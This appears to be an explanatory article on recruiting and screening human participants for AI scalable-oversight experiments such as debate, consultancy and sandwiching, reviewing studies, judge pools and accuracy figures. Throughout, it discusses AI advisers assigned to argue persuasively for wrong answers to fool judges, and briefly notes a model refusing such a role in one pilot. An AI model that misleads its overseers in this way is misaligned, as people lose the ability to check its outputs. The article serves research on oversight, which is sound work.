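# Recruiting and screening human participants for AI oversight experiments

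## What an oversight experiment asks of its participants

An oversight experiment measures how well people judge AI outputs that they cannot easily check alone. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of which answers are good, and those judgments become less trustworthy as the systems learn more than the people judging them know. Researchers therefore test arrangements that might help a less informed person reach the right verdict. The participants' verdicts are the data, so how researchers recruit, admit and exclude people affects the result.

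A session from a recent study shows the usual set-up. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid people to name the culprit in a detective story they had not read. In one of the four stories, "Our Quarterback Is Missing", a high-school football star called Eddie vanishes the day before an away game. One language model argues that Eddie's mother is behind it, and another blames Eddie himself. Each model speaks three times, first setting out facts that favour its side, then making its accusation, then rebutting the other. The participant must mark each speech as read before the next one opens, and at the end picks a suspect. The session takes about fifteen minutes and pays $4.50, with another 50 cents for choosing correctly. (The mother did it.)

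The participant is the *judge*, the person who gives the verdict on an AI output, argument or debate. The format is *debate*, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Both debaters are models that can draw on the whole story, while the judge has only what they choose to tell. This difference in knowledge, skill or access to information is the *expertise gap*.

### Baselines and the accuracy measure

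Debate results need a baseline, and the usual one is *consultancy*, from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. The researchers meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is similar, since one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

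In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it would itself give. This is closer to normal chatbot use than a setup in which the adviser is wrong half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested open consultancy alongside debate and ordinary consultancy, with language models as judges.

The main outcome in all these formats is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match an answer the researchers already know to be right. For consultancy, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, averaged over the two possible assignments:

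accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the adviser is right + accuracy when the adviser is wrong)

If advisers argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, a judge who believes every adviser scores 50%, the same as guessing. In open consultancy, where advisers choose which answer to argue for, the same judge would score 90% with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, without evaluating any arguments. Accuracy should therefore be reported with a floor and a ceiling. Khan and colleagues took their floor from "naive" judges, who saw only the question and the two possible answers, and their ceiling from earlier readers who had the full text and got 89% right.

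### Where the design came from

The case for running such studies carefully with people goes back to Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that any plan to align AI with human judgement rests on facts about human reasoning and bias that only experiments can establish. Language models of the time could not hold a real debate, so they proposed using human debaters as well as human judges, with no machine learning. Several of the questions they listed concern recruitment: how well a person picked at random would judge, whether researchers could tell good judges from bad, whether skill in one field would carry over to another, and how far training would help. Their intuition was that judges above some threshold of ability would do better with debate than without it, while debaters would exploit the weaknesses of judges below it. They warned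 that this threshold might vary from question to question. If they were right, a study could reach opposite conclusions depending on the ability of its participants.

Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The design uses a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model, and the researchers check whether that group's results match those of the more capable group. For instance, people who barely know French might supervise a translation model, and fluent speakers would score the results. Michael and colleagues credit Samuel Bowman and colleagues with putting the idea into practice in 2022. Most later studies drop the more capable group and score verdicts against an answer key, which Kenton and colleagues call a simplified form of sandwiching.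 This saves a good deal of money because the researchers only have to recruit non-experts.

How hard those non-experts are to find depends on how the researchers create the expertise gap. Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read in full. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story per round. Almost any careful reader who has not seen the story can be a non-expert for this design. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and relied on the debating model to know more than the judges. Because they withheld nothing from the judges, the gap exists only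 if the researchers recruit people who lack the knowledge.

### Three requirements

Participants in an oversight experiment stand in for a future overseer. Researchers use their answers to learn how that overseer would fare against a system that knows more than the overseer does, not to settle the questions themselves. A participant can represent that overseer only if they are a real person who answers unaided, makes an effort, and knows neither too much nor too little about the question.

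"Unaided" means without help from outside the protocol. Some studies let participants search the web, and nearly all give them an AI system to listen to, but those aids are part of what the researchers are testing, whereas a private chatbot in another browser tab is not. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) studied how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving generative AI, using 212 people who were recruited through the crowd platform Prolific and finished the task. The researchers rejected nine of them, about 4%, after Prolific's automatic checks flagged signs of AI use, which the instructions had banned. The number who cheated could be higher or lower. In an oversight experiment, such cheating could bias the results as well as add noise. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but gave mixed results for language models acting as judges, so every answer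 a chatbot writes could pull the human result towards the machine one.

The damage from lack of effort is easier to calculate. Suppose attentive judges would score 80% in debate and 70% in consultancy, but a fifth of the participants in each group click at random. The random clickers average 50%, so the measured scores fall to 74% and 66%, and the ten-point difference shrinks to eight. In a small sample, this can hide a modest real effect. Researchers try to prevent low effort partly through the conditions they offer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* recruited on a Sunday so that people with weekday jobs could take part with undivided attention. Liu and colleagues used a minimum viewing time for each speech and the bonus for a correct verdict.

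Even well-chosen judges have lapses. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were members of a university debate team and other people close to the research, who were paid by the hour and competed on a leaderboard. The researchers reviewed the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of them and had stopped after a single round in 25%. The difficulty of the task may explain some of these lapses. Real overseers would presumably have lapses as well, so an experiment that removed them all would overstate how well oversight works.

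The requirement about knowledge is the hardest to meet, because it has two sides. A judge who already knows the answer tells the researchers nothing about the protocol. The problem is worst in open consultancy, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue. They describe a judge who answers whenever they know the answer and otherwise defers to the model. Call the share of questions the judge knows *k* and the model's accuracy *p*. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the questions, this judge's accuracy is

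*k* + (1 − *k*) × *p*

If a judge can already answer 20% of the questions (*k*) and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time (*p*), the pair scores 80%. The model alone would score 75%, and the judge alone, guessing on the other two-option questions, would score 60%. Oversight seems to have worked because the pair outscores both members, but the judge has caught errors only on questions they could already answer. The pair's advantage over the model alone is *k* × (1 − *p*), so it shrinks as the model improves, falling to one percentage point when the model is right 95% of the time.

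Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the 2022 sandwiching study. They reanalysed its transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 turns on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and that those who exchanged none did best. The pattern was absent on questions about long stories, where nobody could have known the answers beforehand. This evidence is only suggestive, since harder questions probably also produce longer conversations.

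Knowing too little is just as much of a problem. Irving and Askell required that a judge be able to check at least some facts. In one of their informal trials, two specialists in theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson whether two classes of problem, called P and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. A researcher who saw only the verdict might have blamed the debate method instead of the judge's misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

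Researchers can measure what judges know by asking them before the arguments begin. Michael and colleagues had judges state a probability for each answer before the debate. In 91% of debates it lay between 45% and 55%, meaning the judges had almost no idea which answer was right. Carro and colleagues also took a verdict and a confidence rating first, and they balanced the sample so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general subject. Without such a baseline, researchers cannot distinguish what judges learned from the debate from what they already believed.

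### Two ways recruitment can mislead

A study can meet all three requirements and still reach a wrong conclusion because of who participated. Its comparison between conditions may be wrong even for those participants, which is a failure of *internal validity*, or right for them but a poor guide to real overseers, which is a failure of *external validity*.

The study by Michael and colleagues illustrates the internal risk. They collected data from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Their judges also differed a good deal in skill, and the best two got all 36 of their human debates right. If one condition had more of the stronger judges, part of the difference between debate and consultancy would come from the judges themselves. The researchers disclosed the problem and ran partial controls for it.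 Random assignment to conditions is the standard remedy, provided that people do not drop out of one condition more than another.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) illustrates the external risk. Its participants stood in for court staff and decided whether each case met a list of legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. Staff typically spend about four minutes on a case, but the researchers allowed participants ten because they were inexperienced. The experiment could accurately measure how much the assistant helps novices with ten minutes, and a court could still be wrong to expect the same effect for experienced staff with four. Random assignment does not solve this problem, since everyone assigned comes from the same unrepresentative group.

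Screening can strengthen a study's internal validity but weaken its external validity. Removing weak or careless judges makes the comparison between conditions sharper, but the remaining group resembles fewer of the people who might one day do the job. Irving and Askell were fairly relaxed about this. They argued that most social science tries to describe people as they are, whereas alignment research is closer to engineering and may train its judges or drop the poor ones, so long as the filter does not introduce too much bias. That seems right if the eventual overseers will go through the same filter, but the argument is weaker when a study screens its judges hard and then draws conclusions about people in general.

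### Four kinds of pool

The *pool* is the population from which researchers draw their participants, and oversight experiments have used four kinds. A *crowd platform* is an online marketplace, such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many people take short paid studies. Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts of 369 judges recruited this way. A *contractor pool* is a smaller group of paid workers, selected by a vendor or by the researchers, who can stay for weeks. Khan and colleagues hired 30 through the annotation company Pareto and kept 21 after training and testing. Students and staff are the easiest people for researchers to reach. All 19 participants in the study by Michael and colleagues worked for New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. *Domain experts* have the training or experience to check the answers in a field. In *Training AI Scientists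 to Replicate Research* (2026), 20 people who had doctorates or were studying for them ranked AI agents' attempts to reproduce published findings.

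## Deciding whom the participants stand for

Whether participants count as non-experts depends on the questions, so the same recruits can be non-experts in one study and not in another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put questions from nine published collections to more than 420 people on Prolific. Three to five people answered each question, and the researchers compared the majority answer with that of a language model, GPT-5-mini. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority answer was right 44% of the time and the model's 68%. On Hidden Agenda, a test of spotting deception, the figures were 83% and 82%. A debate study that recruited from this pool would therefore have an expertise gap on the science questions but not on Hidden Agenda.

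Eligibility rules have to come from the research question. Suppose the question is whether people with no legal training can tell when a model's legal advice is wrong. The study then needs a *ceiling* on legal knowledge, which excludes anyone who has studied or practised law. It also needs a *floor* that excludes anyone who can't follow a page of argument, since the overseer in the question can. If the question were whether a model helps practising lawyers to catch errors, the same ceiling would exclude the people the study is about.

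*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes both limits in its definition of the less capable group in a sandwiching experiment. These participants understand the task and try to do it well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model doing it.

### Setting a ceiling and a floor

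Recchia and colleagues planned such limits for an experiment on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They preregistered that they would admit only people with no professional experience of law or medicine and no experience of Lojban. Participants also had to have taken an earlier test of logical reasoning, which could have served as a lower limit. So many people from that test dropped out that the researchers abandoned both limits after a 20-person pilot. They then admitted any Prolific user in the United Kingdom who had a computer and an approval rate (the share of past submissions that researchers accepted) of at least 97%. Dropping the limit on expertise may have let in some specialists. When the same team later asked 116 freelancers about their backgrounds, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and ten in law.

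Setting a minimum standard also reduces the number of participants. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, the mock-jury study, required people to answer skills questions correctly before they could start. They had unlimited attempts and learned after each one which answers were wrong, but the researchers encouraged anyone who was struggling to give up. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 dropped out, though some may have left for other reasons. Liu and colleagues set a less demanding standard for their detective stories, with a comprehension check and a practice round before the real debate.

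Asking about someone's background is an easy way to exclude people who know too much, but a person without a law degree may still know the rule in question. A short test on separate questions from the same field measures the knowledge itself. It has to be long enough to distinguish knowledge from luck. A person who guesses at ten two-option questions will get eight or more right about 5% of the time, so a cut-off at eight would wrongly exclude about one in twenty people who are only guessing.

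Researchers can also ask judges for a verdict before showing them the arguments, as Michael and colleagues did, and then analyse separately the questions whose answers the judges already knew. This avoids turning people away, but self-rated confidence is a poor guide to what judges know. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right on 55% of two-option questions before they consulted the model, and on 60% when they said they were doing more than guessing.

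### The 2022 sandwiching study

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company that also qualified and trained them. Five answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level. The other five answered four-option questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a language model, and then a different 100 without it. Unlike real overseers, they saw the correct answer after every question, which let them find out which ways of questioning the model worked.

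On MMLU, people alone and the model alone both scored 57.2%, and people with the model scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, people alone scored 48.6%, the model alone 59.2%, and people with the model 76.8%. Better automatic prompting raised the model's scores to about 66% on MMLU and 67% on QuALITY, but people working with the model still scored roughly ten points higher. Published estimates for experts were 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY, so the model's scores with better prompting fell between those of the participants and the experts, as sandwiching requires. In 2022 this was encouraging evidence that people working with an unreliable model could get better answers than the model gave when asked directly.

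These averages cover only eight of the ten participants. In each group, one person did far better than the rest without the model, scoring 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model's best score. The researchers removed them because neither seemed to lack anything the model could supply. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

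This ceiling was sensible, but the researchers applied it late. With only five people in the group, keeping the trivia expert would have raised the unaided MMLU average from 57% to about 63%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that the removals made it harder to observe cases in which the model failed to help. A rule fixed beforehand, such as excluding anyone who beats the model on a separate practice set, would probably have removed the same two people without letting the researchers choose the cutoff after seeing the scores.

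### Knowing or deferring

A second concern is that the remaining participants may not have reached their answers by questioning the model carefully. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues linked correct answers on MMLU to shorter conversations with the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, where correct answers came after 3.6 messages on average and wrong ones after 5.8. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, one might have expected correct answers to follow longer conversations. The pattern fits people who answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest.

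The earlier formula for this strategy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × *p*, where *k* is the share of answers the judge knows and *p* is the model's accuracy. If *k* is 0.30 and *p* is 0.75, the pair scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.825, or 82.5%. That is 7.5 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy, even though the judge has checked nothing the model wrote.

The MMLU result fits this formula closely. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, an unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 is roughly 0.57. With *k* at 0.43 and *p* at 0.572, the formula gives 75.6%, and the pairs scored 75.4%.

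Despite this match, some participants may have checked the model's answers. The calculation ignores partial knowledge, which often lets people eliminate an option or two. It also uses the model's score when asked once, directly. Using the 66% that the model reached with better prompting raises the prediction to about 80%. Participants' notes also describe cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the chat in between so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

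Prior knowledge or deference to the model explains much less of the results on QuALITY, where nobody knew the stories and the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Participants asked the model to quote the relevant passage and then searched the story to see whether the quotation was real, which worked because they had the text to check against. The reanalysis therefore weakens the 2022 evidence from MMLU but leaves the evidence from QuALITY largely intact.

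#### The independence assumption

The formula assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions the judge knows as on the others. In practice, the questions that people find easy are often easy for models too. Call the model's accuracy on the known questions *a*. The judge improves on the model only where the judge knows the answer and the model gets it wrong, so the general formula is

accuracy = *p* + *k* × (1 − *a*)

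In the example above, the model was right on 75% of the questions the judge knows (*a*), the same as its overall accuracy, and the gain was 7.5 points. The gain would shrink to 1.5 points if the model were right on 95% of those questions, and grow to 15 points if it were right on only half.

Xu and colleagues measured something close to this gain. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of their questions. Based on the overall scores, this figure would have been between 13% and 16% if the errors had been unrelated, depending on whether one counts individual answers or majority votes. People and the model tended to fail on the same questions, partly because some of the collections were hard for everyone. The simple formula therefore overestimates the gain for a mix of questions like this one.

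The gain also shrinks as the model improves. With *k* at 0.30 and independent errors, a model that is right 99% of the time gives the pair a score of 99.3%, but the judge adds only 0.3 points of that.

A pair's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight. A better measure is how often judges answer correctly when the model is wrong and they did not already know the answer. A judge who relies on prior knowledge when they have it and otherwise defers to the model gets all of these questions wrong.

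Recent studies disagree about how much people can add. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people check factual claims by deployed language models. When the researchers gave them the cases on which an AI rater was unsure, along with relevant evidence, the combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone. Xu and colleagues divided the work in a similar way across their wider range of subjects, but without assistance, and gained 0.4 points. When they showed people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure, people mostly adopted good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17 points if the model had been right and by a statistically insignificant five points if it had been wrong.

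### Specialist questions for ordinary participants

Recchia and colleagues designed their own experiment so that participants would rarely know the answers. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, got exactly three of each person's four right when asked directly. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without using the web, and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

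Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its first answer every time. Participants who had read arguments for both sides scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and those who had not read them scored 69%.

Participants scored about four points lower than the model because they rejected good answers more often than they fixed bad ones. They gave 768 final answers in total. The model had been wrong on 192 of those questions, and participants got 72 of them right. Of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly, participants got about 100 wrong.

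The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant had reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. Four participants seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned nothing useful, and one had broken the rules by consulting an outside source. Only one reported having known the answer already, which suggests that the questions were hard enough to make the abandoned ceiling unnecessary. In the remaining 40, participants had caught the model in contradictions, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. These 40 conversations account for about a fifth of the model's errors and are the best evidence of real oversight in the experiment.

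### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in their participants, questions and model. The last column of the table rests on two assumptions: that people either know an answer or guess, and that the model's errors are spread evenly. That column leaves out QuALITY because nobody could have known the answers to its questions in advance.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone | People with model | Know-or-defer prediction |
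|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options (Bowman and colleagues) | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| QuALITY, four options (Bowman and colleagues) | 48.6% | 59.2% | 76.8% | – |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, two options (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% | 77.5% |

Guessing alone gives 50% on the two-option specialist questions and 25% on the four-option MMLU questions, so the similar scores of 55% and 57.2% reflect different amounts of knowledge. Corrected for guessing, people knew about 10% of the specialist answers and 43% of the MMLU answers. The formula predicts that this prior knowledge would lift a pair above the model by 2.5 points on the specialist questions and 18 points on MMLU. That accounts for most of the difference between the studies, which found a loss of four points on the specialist questions and a gain of 18 on MMLU.

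Prior knowledge also seems to matter more here than the quality of the model. If the model in the Prolific experiment had been as weak as the 2022 model, the predicted gain would rise only from 2.5 points to about four. If the Prolific participants had known as many answers as the MMLU group, the predicted gain would rise to nearly eleven. But knowledge depends on both the people and the questions, and no group answered both sets of questions. The questions probably caused most of the difference in knowledge, because there is little reason to think the MMLU group would have known much about Lojban.

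That still leaves the Prolific participants about six points below what they would have scored by knowing or deferring. They had less practice, answering four questions each instead of 100, and they never learned whether their answers were right. But the MMLU and QuALITY participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work with the model, so practice probably explains little of the gap. The tutorial in the Prolific experiment also taught the questioning techniques that the 2022 participants had found useful.

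Low effort is one possible explanation, which Recchia and colleagues raise themselves. The median time per question was seven minutes. But low effort is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a later experiment by the same team, with better-paid freelancers who could search the web, also ended slightly below the model's 75%. The model's inconsistency may also have contributed. It sometimes switched from a wrong answer to a right one during a conversation, and presumably also from right to wrong, so a participant who trusted whatever it said in the chat would not necessarily have matched its original score.

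### Judges who could not program

Both studies used topics that participants might already know something about. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt at New York University to create a much larger knowledge gap by recruiting people with no programming experience to judge questions about code. The researchers hired five judges through Pareto, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. Judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output the program would produce. Language models argued for an output in either a debate or a consultancy, and judges could also search the web.

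Each of the two pilots had ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions. The first used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, and judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies. Ten verdicts per format are far too few to show which format works better. The high consultancy scores were still a warning, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time should be able to mislead someone who knows nothing about the subject.

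Some of the questions could be answered without programming skill. One program counted the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below 12, and the possible outputs were 4 and 6, or 10 and 2. Anyone who can work out what the program is counting can do this on paper. One judge reported solving a computation step by step without relying on the models. Excluding programmers does not exclude people who can trace a simple program by hand, and only a trial with the actual questions would have revealed this.

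The judges also lacked some of the skill they needed to check the arguments. They averaged about two searches or fewer per session, and their searches were often poor. Several searched for a variable name, a label the programmer made up, because they could not tell it from a word with a fixed meaning in the programming language. If a judge has no outside facts, a dishonest debater could in principle invent a consistent but false version of the language. One commenter on the post doubted that these judges resembled the people who would oversee a superintelligent system, since the judges could have asked both models what to search for.

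The project stopped mainly because of the models. On easy questions, they argued badly for wrong answers. One consultant claimed that a program would find a sentence beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world", and defended this by appealing to the program's "abstract" logic. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes switched to arguing for the correct answer. On harder questions, the models arguing for the right answer also made too many mistakes. The experiment never had the persuasive dishonest adviser it was meant to test, so the post does not treat the outcome as evidence against debate.

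Newer models would make fewer honest mistakes, but researchers would still need to choose questions carefully. The pilots drew on two collections, HumanEval and APPS. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which used models as judges, dropped APPS because too many of its answer labels were wrong. It also found that its models had already reached the highest possible scores on an extended version of HumanEval.

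### Ways of creating the gap

Hiding information is the easiest way to create an expertise gap, since any careful reader who has not seen the hidden text can serve as a judge. A time limit has much the same effect, as in the QuALITY task. But these judges can understand everything the debaters reveal, while a future overseer may face arguments that remain difficult even with all the evidence available. This is why the New York University team wanted judges who could not program. The type of gap may also affect results. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that debate helped judges who lacked access to a text, but did not consistently beat answering directly when judges and debaters had the same information.

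Recruiting people without a skill comes closer to that future situation, but the range of suitable participants is narrow. They must be unable to work out the answer alone but still able to recognise a good reason. The models must have the skill and be able to use it to argue persuasively for either side. A researcher can test whether participants meet both of their conditions before the study, and should also test the models, ideally by checking that a dishonest consultant fools a fair number of participants.

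Choosing obscure topics allows researchers to recruit from the general public. Carro and colleagues recruited on Prolific, requiring English as a first language and an approval rate of 95%, but they did not test participants' knowledge of the topics. They relied instead on the topics being unfamiliar and on asking for a verdict before the debate. But whether a topic is unfamiliar depends on the participants. One of their examples concerns whether supersonic aircraft ever existed, and anyone who remembers Concorde would know that they did.

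Obscurity also does not guarantee that judges start out neutral. In the main debate condition, judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate, which is worse than guessing, and 57.6% afterwards. Many of them held false beliefs, so the debate had to change their minds as well as inform them. Such judges suit a study of how people overcome false beliefs better than a study of people who simply don't know the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people for their existing views on COVID-19 to study how judges overcome false beliefs.

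A subject that is obscure to people may not be obscure to a model. Before reading the debates, and without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement about 85% of the time. The same questions produced a wide gap for the human judges and a small one for the model judges, so a comparison between the two groups has to account for that difference.

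## How the choice of judges changed results in debate and consultancy experiments

Debate helped human judges considerably in some experiments and not at all in others. The judges ranged from the researchers themselves to strangers on Prolific, but the studies also differed in their questions, debaters and rules, so the choice of judges may not explain the different results. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence of the judges' effect because fewer things change at once.

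### Three attempts with the same questions

The oldest results come from QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Judges saw the debaters' arguments and had 90 seconds with the story, but the arguments did not significantly improve their accuracy. A later two-turn version had the same outcome.

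Michael and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, tried again in 2023 and got a positive result. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The team suggested three reasons for the change, none of which was the quality of the judges. Their judges saw only quotations from the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. Judges could also ask questions, and a debate lasted until the judge ended it, so a debater who lied always risked another rebuttal.

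In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, with language models as the debaters, judges answered 88% of questions correctly in debate and 78% in consultancy. The study weakens two of the three explanations, because judges did just as well when they only read fixed three-round transcripts as when they could intervene in the debate. The most likely explanation is therefore that the story was hidden from judges.

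| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 New York University employees: 12 student debaters, 6 members of the research team and a master's student | 21 contractors, from 30 hired through Pareto |
| Preparation | Learning on the job, with the right answer after every session and regular group reviews | A week of training with answers, a week of testing without them, a calibration exercise and seven earlier experiments |
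| Debaters | The participants themselves, or GPT-4 in separate conditions | GPT-4 Turbo, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts |
| Length | As many rounds as the judge wanted, at a small cost in points | Three rounds |
| Debate accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| Consultancy accuracy | 74% | 78% |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points in both studies, and the contractors scored four points higher than the students in each format. The evidence doesn't support concluding that contractors judge slightly better than students or that debate helps both groups equally. Before their main experiment, Khan and colleagues changed the questions, the debating models and the word limits while keeping the same judges. Accuracy on fixed debate transcripts ranged from 86% to 92%, so a four-point difference between two studies is almost no evidence of a difference between their judges.

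Changing the debaters had a larger effect. Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. Judges from the same pool scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, so debate no longer had an advantage. This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4 consultants.

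The first experiment by Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as the university study, without the later search for persuasive drafts. Their judges scored at least 86% in debates, compared with 78% for the university judges. Better judging might account for some of that gap. But the two teams gave the model different instructions, and in the university debates, GPT-4 wasted 35% of the text it quoted on repeating earlier quotations.

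### Researchers as judges

According to one of the paper's co-authors, the better half of the university judges each judged correctly in at least 90% of their human debates, and the two with perfect records were both co-authors. The same co-author argued that more careful judging could have raised accuracy in debate to 90% or more.

Those two people gave 36 of the 154 verdicts in human debates. Without them, accuracy in debate falls from 84% to about 79%. This would halve the gap between debate and consultancy if consultancy accuracy stayed at 74%, but the two also judged in the other formats, so that figure could change too. A judge with average accuracy would get 36 debates right in a row about once in 500 attempts. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it is more plausible than those odds suggest, because these were the best two of 19 judges and were singled out only after the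 results were known.

Researchers who serve as judges also have advantages that other judges lack. In this study, the right answer was whichever one the question's writer had marked, so it helped to know how people wrote the questions and what mistakes those writers tended to make. The team explained this to every judge, but the researchers who chose the questions presumably understood it best. They also knew which result would count as a success.

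Michael and colleagues checked whether changes in who was judging could have produced their result. They fitted a model that gives each judge a level of skill and then estimates the effect of the format. For human debaters, it takes this form:

log-odds of a correct verdict = 1.8 − 0.7 (in consultancy only) + the judge's skill

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. For a judge of average skill, the model gives an accuracy of 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy. This gap is about as large as in the raw figures, so differences between judges probably did not create debate's advantage, though the gap is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The model does not adjust for differences between debaters, and the mix of debaters also changed over those months.

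The same model implies that the choice of judges matters more in consultancy than in debate. It estimates that most judges, those within one standard deviation of the average, would score between 79% and 90% in human debates, between 60% and 86% in human consultancies, and between 52% and 97% in consultancies with GPT-4 as the consultant. The consultancy ranges are rough because each rests on fewer than 100 consultancies.

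### Contractors chosen for agreement

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern among their contractors, whose accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy. The judges differed most in how often they caught a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Some of that variation is noise, since each judge saw only about eleven such consultancies in the main experiment. Still, the pattern appeared in two quite different pools of judges. A plausible explanation is that judges in a consultancy have to find the lie without an opponent to point it out, and some people are much better at cross-examination than others.

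Screening out weak judges will probably raise the consultancy score more than the debate score, and so shrink the measured advantage of debate. In the model fitted to the university data, debate's advantage over consultancy is about eight points for a judge whose skill is one standard deviation above average and 14 points for a judge one standard deviation below. Irving and Askell had expected roughly the opposite, with debate helping strong judges and possibly harming weak ones. The comparison is not decisive, because strong judges have less room to improve and probably nobody in either pool fell below the threshold that Irving and Askell had in mind.

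The contractors were unrepresentative of the public. Pareto recruited them through referrals and vetted them, and all were fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning. The researchers paid them $35 an hour. The 30 recruits first judged 24 easy questions, seeing the right answer after each, and then 24 hard ones without seeing the answers. The researchers dropped anyone who was in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges or whose written explanations were poor.

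The researchers ignored accuracy when making this cut because they wanted a method that would still work on hard questions whose answers nobody can check. When they later compared the two measures, ranking the workers by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The cut had therefore removed mostly weaker judges, and the 88% is the accuracy of the better judges in a group that had already been selected. If the nine who left would have scored 75% in debate, the original 30 would have averaged 84%, the same as the university judges.

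Those who stayed also had a lot of practice, having each given more than 100 verdicts in earlier experiments before the main one began, though without learning which were right. In a survey of them partway through, 75% of respondents said debates were easier to judge than consultancies. An overseer new to these formats might do worse than these judges in both, but we can't tell from this study how much worse.

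### Recruiting by belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited judges for their views on COVID-19, whereas the university judges and contractors had no opinion about the stories. Prolific listed 39,736 eligible people, who were fluent in English, lived in the United States and had a recorded position for or against the vaccines. Of these, 650 completed a survey about where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work.

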